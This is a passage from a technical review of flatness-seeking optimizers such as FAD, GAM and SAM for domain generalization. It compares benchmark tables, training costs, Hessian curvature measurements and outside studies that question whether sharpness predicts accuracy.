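The group also combined FAD with existing domain generalization methods and reported that FAD with SWAD surpassed the previous state of the art. That comparison uses the group's own rerun of SWAD. In the original SWAD paper, Cha and colleagues reported a higher average for SWAD than the group reported for FAD and SWAD together.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
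|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, SWAD paper | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| Adam, FAD paper | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| SWAD, as published | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD, group's rerun | 86.8 | 79.1 | 70.1 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 65.3 |
| FAD + SWAD | 88.5 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 66.5 |

The published SWAD average was 0.4 points higher than the average for FAD with SWAD. Cha and colleagues also reached 67.3 by combining SWAD with CORAL, a method that aligns the statistics of a network's features across domains. The group's best result, 66.7 for FAD with a different averaging method called EoA, is lower than both. FAD with SWAD scores higher than the published SWAD results on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, but 2.5 points lower on Terra Incognita and 1.5 lower on DomainNet.

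Plain Adam also scores lower in the FAD paper on those two datasets, which suggests that something in the setup is responsible. Both groups used a pretrained ResNet-50 and 15,000 steps on DomainNet, so neither the network nor the length of training explains the gap there. Cha and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.00005, used 32 images per domain in each batch, and searched a reduced range of other settings. In the FAD paper's search space, the learning rate varies about thirtyfold and the batch size ranges from 8 to 45. The best of twenty random trials over that space could easily be worse than a good default.

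If the setup lowers every method's score, FAD with SWAD might beat 66.9 under the original conditions. The group did not test this, and combining flatness methods doesn't always raise the score. In the SWAD paper, SAM with SWAD averages 65.5, less than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the parameters visited during training less diverse, so averaging them helps less. Their SAM scores, 79.4 on VLCS and 69.6 on OfficeHome, are higher than FAD's. Scores therefore differ about as much between research groups as between optimizers.

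The comparisons within the FAD paper are fairer, and most of them favour FAD. Its average is 1.2 points higher than Adam's when both are combined with SWAD, 1.4 points higher with CORAL, and 1.3 points higher with Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains. But FAD scores lower than Adam on DomainNet with Fishr (43.8 against 44.7) and lower than AdamW on VLCS with CORAL (78.9 against 79.5).

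### Training time

FAD is slower than Adam because it computes four gradients, but it is faster than GAM. On average over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and NICO++, 5,000 steps take 1,614 seconds with Adam, 3,326 with SAM, 5,058 with FAD and 8,074 with GAM. Comparing optimizers after the same number of steps therefore gives the flatness methods much more computing time than Adam.

Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer, which allows a comparison at nearly equal training time. Adam averages 77.3% after 15,000 steps and 4,479 seconds, while FAD averages 78.7% after 5,000 steps and 5,058 seconds. FAD still leads, but again mostly because of PACS, where it is 4.2 points ahead. On the other three datasets it leads by an average of 0.4 points, and on OfficeHome Adam is ahead, 69.6% to 69.2%.

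In the same data, however, GAM takes longer than SAM to reach the same accuracy. SAM reaches 77.6% after 10,000 steps and 6,507 seconds, while GAM reaches it after 5,000 steps and 8,074 seconds. After 15,000 steps both average 78.0%, but GAM has taken more than twice as long.

The most practical result in the GAM paper is probably that training is much faster when only some of the steps use GAM. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, applying it at every step cuts the training speed to 25% of SGD's and gives 79.53% accuracy. With GAM on a tenth of the steps and a larger α, the speed is 75% of SGD's and the accuracy is 79.42%. Zhang and colleagues put the overhead at less than 25%, but at 75% of SGD's speed each epoch takes a third longer. This version is still faster than SAM, which runs at about half of SGD's speed and scores 79.27%.

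### Curvature and accuracy

Both papers report that the group's methods reach flatter minima. The GAM measurements are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, halfway through training and at the end:

| Method | Largest eigenvalue, epoch 100 | Largest eigenvalue, epoch 200 | Trace, epoch 200 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 9.51 | 20.83 | 1,573 | 78.32 |
| SAM | 10.33 | 5.22 | 542 | 79.27 |
| SGD + GAM | 4.32 | 2.39 | 369 | 79.53 |
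| SAM + GAM | 2.08 | 1.74 | 366 | 80.45 |

GAM clearly lowers curvature, and the networks that are flatter at the end of training are also more accurate. But larger drops in curvature don't always come with larger gains in accuracy. The largest eigenvalue for SGD with GAM is less than half that for SAM, yet accuracy is only 0.26 points higher. SAM with GAM is another 0.92 points more accurate, with almost the same trace as SGD with GAM.

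To test FAD, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the art, cartoon and photo domains of PACS with six optimizers. They found that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue were both lowest with FAD, and much lower with all three flatness methods than with SGD, Adam and AdamW. FAD was also the most accurate on sketches, the domain left out of training. But Adam scored 72.7% on sketches and SGD 60.3%, although the group classes both as high-curvature optimizers. Something other than the difference between flat and sharp minima must account for much of that 12-point gap.

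Flatness and accuracy rose together when the group changed the optimizer, but these measurements cannot show that flatness caused the gain. Each method also changes the direction and length of the training steps, which could separately improve accuracy and lower curvature. Differences in the scale of the weights could also account for some of the change in curvature. A causal test would have to vary flatness while holding the rest of training fixed, and neither paper does this.

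## What other researchers found and how the papers were received

### Sharpness as a predictor of accuracy

If flatness improves generalization, flatter networks should tend to be more accurate than sharper ones trained on the same data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They measured adaptive sharpness, which resembles zeroth-order flatness but allows larger changes to larger parameters. In their ImageNet experiments, each parameter could change by up to 0.2% of its size. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten also multiplies the permitted changes by ten, so the rescaling objection does not apply. They also tried a version that normalizes the network's outputs, because scaling up the outputs can lower the sharpness of a classifier that already labels every training image correctly.

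They compared sharpness with test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks every pair of networks. The correlation is 1 if the flatter network has the lower error in every pair, −1 if it has the higher error in every pair, and near 0 if there is no pattern. They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. They found no support for either hypothesis in any of their settings.

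One group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalized outputs, sharpness separated networks trained with parts randomly switched off from those trained without this, but not accurate networks from inaccurate ones. Without normalization, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error, both on ImageNet and on three sets of unfamiliar images: artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

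The second group is closer to FAD's setting because its models start from a pretrained network. It consisted of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a far larger dataset than ImageNet, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate versions on ImageNet, and the flatter versions were consistently less accurate on the three unfamiliar sets. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, because a high rate leads to flatter minima but also overwrites more of the pretraining that makes CLIP robust to unfamiliar images. FAD flattens the minimum with a penalty instead of a higher learning rate, so it may not cause the same harm. Still, the result shows that flatness on the training data can increase while OOD accuracy falls.

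They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same task with different random seeds. The copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of unfamiliar sentences, but the correlation between error rate and sharpness did not exceed 0.04 on any test set.

A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, with 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers, was more favourable to flatness. Among ResNets trained on images altered in the same ways, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers it was −0.68 without normalization. The curvature measurements in the GAM paper compare ResNet-18s that differ in their optimizer. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that flatness and accuracy go together in narrow comparisons of this kind.

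They did not measure first-order flatness, but at a small radius it would probably have given similar rankings. Where the slope is not zero, the rise in loss over a very short distance is roughly proportional to the slope, so both kinds of flatness are close to ρ times the gradient norm at the current parameters. Very close to a minimum, where the loss is nearly quadratic, the two measures also rank networks identically. Their results are weaker evidence about larger radii, where first-order flatness could in principle provide extra information.

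A simple model helps explain why no sharpness measure works everywhere. Suppose each coefficient of a linear predictor is the product of two trained weights. With a suitable rescaling, the average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute coefficient. A predictor with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has an average-case sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while one with coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has 2 and 0.5. The first is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. The average-case measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if they all do. Zeroth-order and first-order flatness are both worst-case measures.

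### The largest Hessian eigenvalue

The GAM paper cites *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2023) to support using the largest Hessian eigenvalue as a measure of flatness. Kaur and colleagues concluded that this eigenvalue has limited power to explain generalization, so the citation supports the claim that researchers commonly use the measure, but not the claim that a small eigenvalue predicts good generalization.

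"On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization" reports that raising the batch size and learning rate together changes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, a common measure of sharpness, without changing test accuracy. SAM lowered the eigenvalue at every batch size, but its accuracy benefit disappeared at large ones. Batch normalization improved accuracy without consistently lowering the eigenvalue, and very heavy dropout lowered the eigenvalue but made accuracy worse. These experiments are closer to a causal test than comparisons of finished networks are, because they change how a network is trained and measure the effect on both the eigenvalue and accuracy.

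Later results are mixed. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) compared ways to choose among checkpoints saved during training on the image dataset CINIC, measuring accuracy on CIFAR. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest eigenvalue gave 55.4% in one experiment and 56.4% in another. The paper's own criterion gave 56.9% and 56.8%, and picked much earlier checkpoints. By contrast, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula that closely tracks the largest eigenvalue, and reports that its value is associated with test performance. About 90% of the solutions had small values, so the result mainly separates typical solutions from a minority of very sharp outliers, and the measure may still be of little use for ranking good networks.

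### Outside tests of GAM

Even if sharpness is a poor predictor across networks, a method that penalizes it may still improve accuracy. The best outside evidence for GAM comes from Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*. They apparently ran GAM themselves, since they mark scores copied from other papers with an asterisk and GAM's scores have none. They used Adam as the base optimizer, whereas Cui's group had used SGD in the FAD comparison.

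The table gives their average accuracy in percent on unfamiliar data. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. "One domain" means they trained on a single domain and tested on the others.

| Test | Ordinary training | SAM | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| PACS, one domain left out | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| PACS, one domain | 66.9 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
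| OfficeHome, one domain left out | 67.0 | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| OfficeHome, one domain | 54.5 | 55.8 | 58.1 |

GAM beats SAM in every row, by an average of 1.1 points. Cui's group reported a smaller lead for GAM on unfamiliar domains. On CIFAR-10-C the lead grows from 0.5 points for the mildest corruptions to 1.6 for the most severe. The PACS differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and ordinary training beats both methods when only one PACS domain is available.

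These results support GAM as a practical method, but they may not show the effect of first-order flatness alone. The code from Cui's group also includes SAM's penalty, so if Shin and colleagues used that code, part of GAM's lead over SAM could come from combining the two penalties.

Shin and colleagues describe FAD but did not test it. Their own method, UDIM, addresses the problem that a minimum that is flat on the training domains may not be flat, or even have low loss, on a new one. UDIM alters each training image in the direction that most increases a mixture of its loss and its gradient norm, then trains the network to behave similarly on the altered and original images. Adding UDIM to GAM raises accuracy from 65.4% to 74.9% when training on one PACS domain, but makes no difference on average when training on one OfficeHome domain. They reported the best results over a range of UDIM settings,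 which may overstate the gains.

The UDIM paper argues that training can reduce every term in its error bound, unlike in SAM's. But the bound includes the largest difference in loss between the training domain and any other domain, including unseen ones. UDIM can only estimate this difference from altered training images, and a slightly altered photograph is still very different from a sketch.

*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compares SAM and seven variants on four smaller tasks, but does not include GAM or FAD. The tasks include recognizing rotated digits and classifying school portraits from later decades than the training photographs. The paper reports that SAM outperforms Adam by an average of 4.76% in relative terms, or about 3.4 percentage points. Using the best variant for each task raises the gain to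 8.01%, or about 5.4 points. Most of SAM's gain comes from one task, where the pixel values of digit images shift and accuracy rises from 85.0% to 93.9%. The SAM runs also used a learning rate ten times higher than the Adam runs, so the sharpness penalty may not explain all of the difference.

### Flatness in each training domain

FAD pools the training domains and penalizes the sharpness of their combined loss. Two research groups argue that this is the wrong sharpness to penalize when the domains differ.

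In *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), a Shanghai team separate from Cui's group, object to how SAM chooses its test point. SAM moves uphill on the pooled loss, and the domain with the steepest slope, usually the one the network has learned least well, dominates that direction. SAM may therefore barely test for sharpness in the domains the network has learned better, and it can also disrupt learning in the harder domain.

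Their method, DISAM, reduces the influence of any domain whose loss is above average. When DISAM computes the uphill direction, the weight on domain *i* is

αᵢ − (2λ/M)(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here αᵢ is the domain's share of the training data, M is the number of domains, Lᵢ is the domain's loss, L̄ is the average loss over domains, and λ (not the Hessian eigenvalue) is a setting, usually 0.1. With three domains of equal size and losses of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, the weights change from 0.333 each to 0.300, 0.340 and 0.360. The adjustment is mild and affects only the point at which the method checks for sharpness. The training step still reduces the ordinary pooled loss at that point.

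The clearest evidence for the objection comes from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset. SAM scored 43.3% on the unseen location, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.9% for DISAM. On new images from the familiar locations, SAM scored 88.9% and ordinary training 93.6%, so SAM seems to have interfered with learning the training domains. Over five datasets, DISAM raised SAM's average on unseen domains from 64.5% to 66.4%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues mention GAM only as related work and do not cite FAD.

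Song, Lee and Hwang (2025) make a related objection in *DGSAM*, that SAM can settle in "fake flat minima", where the pooled loss is flat but the loss in individual domains is sharp. Their method looks for sharpness by moving uphill on one domain's loss after another instead of once on the pooled loss.

Pooling can hide only so much of a domain's sharpness if all the domains have their lowest loss within the radius at the same point. Suppose there are three equally weighted domains, and moving away from that point raises one domain's loss by 0.3. The other two losses cannot fall, so the pooled loss rises by at least 0.1. No domain can therefore be more than three times as sharp as the pooled loss. Pooling hides more than this only where one domain's loss falls as another's rises, for example if their slopes are 10 and −10 and cancel out. This can happen when the network can gain accuracy in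 one domain only by losing it in another, which is plausible when the domains are very different.

The FAD results only partly address these objections. FAD beat SAM on every dataset except Terra Incognita, so a penalty on the pooled loss can evidently help. On Terra Incognita, FAD and SAM tied and both beat Adam, but they scored below the 46.1% to 47.8% that other papers report for ordinary training. A direct test would compare FAD with a domain-by-domain method under the same conditions and measure the sharpness of each domain separately.

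Song and colleagues list five-dataset averages of 65.3% for FAD and 64.4% for GAM, both copied from the FAD paper. They also list SAM at 43.3% on Terra Incognita, which makes FAD appear to lead SAM by 2.4 points, although the two tied on that dataset in the group's own experiment. None of the four outside comparisons reran FAD, so they neither confirm nor contradict its reported scores.

### The group's own criticism of the tests

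In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (CVPR 2024), Han Yu, Xingxuan Zhang, Cui and colleagues questioned how researchers, including themselves, had been testing domain generalization. They argued that information about the test domain can leak into an experiment in two ways. The network may have been pretrained on ImageNet's labelled images, which may resemble the supposedly unseen domain, or researchers may use test-domain accuracy to choose which version of the trained network to report. The group recommended training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several unseen domains instead of one.

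The FAD experiments have the first problem, because they start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels, but they avoid the second. So by the group's later standard, their absolute scores overstate how well the networks handle unfamiliar data.

It is less clear how this affects the ranking of optimizers, since they all began with the same advantage. An optimizer could score well because it preserves more of the pretrained network, as the CLIP results suggest, rather than because it learns something new that transfers. FAD's large gain on sketches, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs, is some evidence against that explanation. Training networks from scratch with each optimizer would be a better check.

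### Reception and later use

CVPR 2023 selected the GAM paper as a "highlight", a label it gave to 235 papers, about 10% of those accepted and 2.6% of those submitted. Reviewers and conference organizers chose the highlights before publication, so the label is little evidence of whether the results hold up elsewhere.

Researchers have also used first-order flatness in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and has to avoid forgetting the earlier ones. *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, which Ang Bian and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, combines zeroth-order and first-order flatness in one objective, much as FAD does. They designed it to be added to existing continual learning methods. The argument for flat minima is more direct here than in domain generalization. Learning a new task moves the parameters away from the minimum for the old task, and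 if that minimum is flat, the loss on the old task rises less. The loss landscape for the old task stays the same, so the argument does not depend on how the landscape for unfamiliar data compares with the one for the training data.
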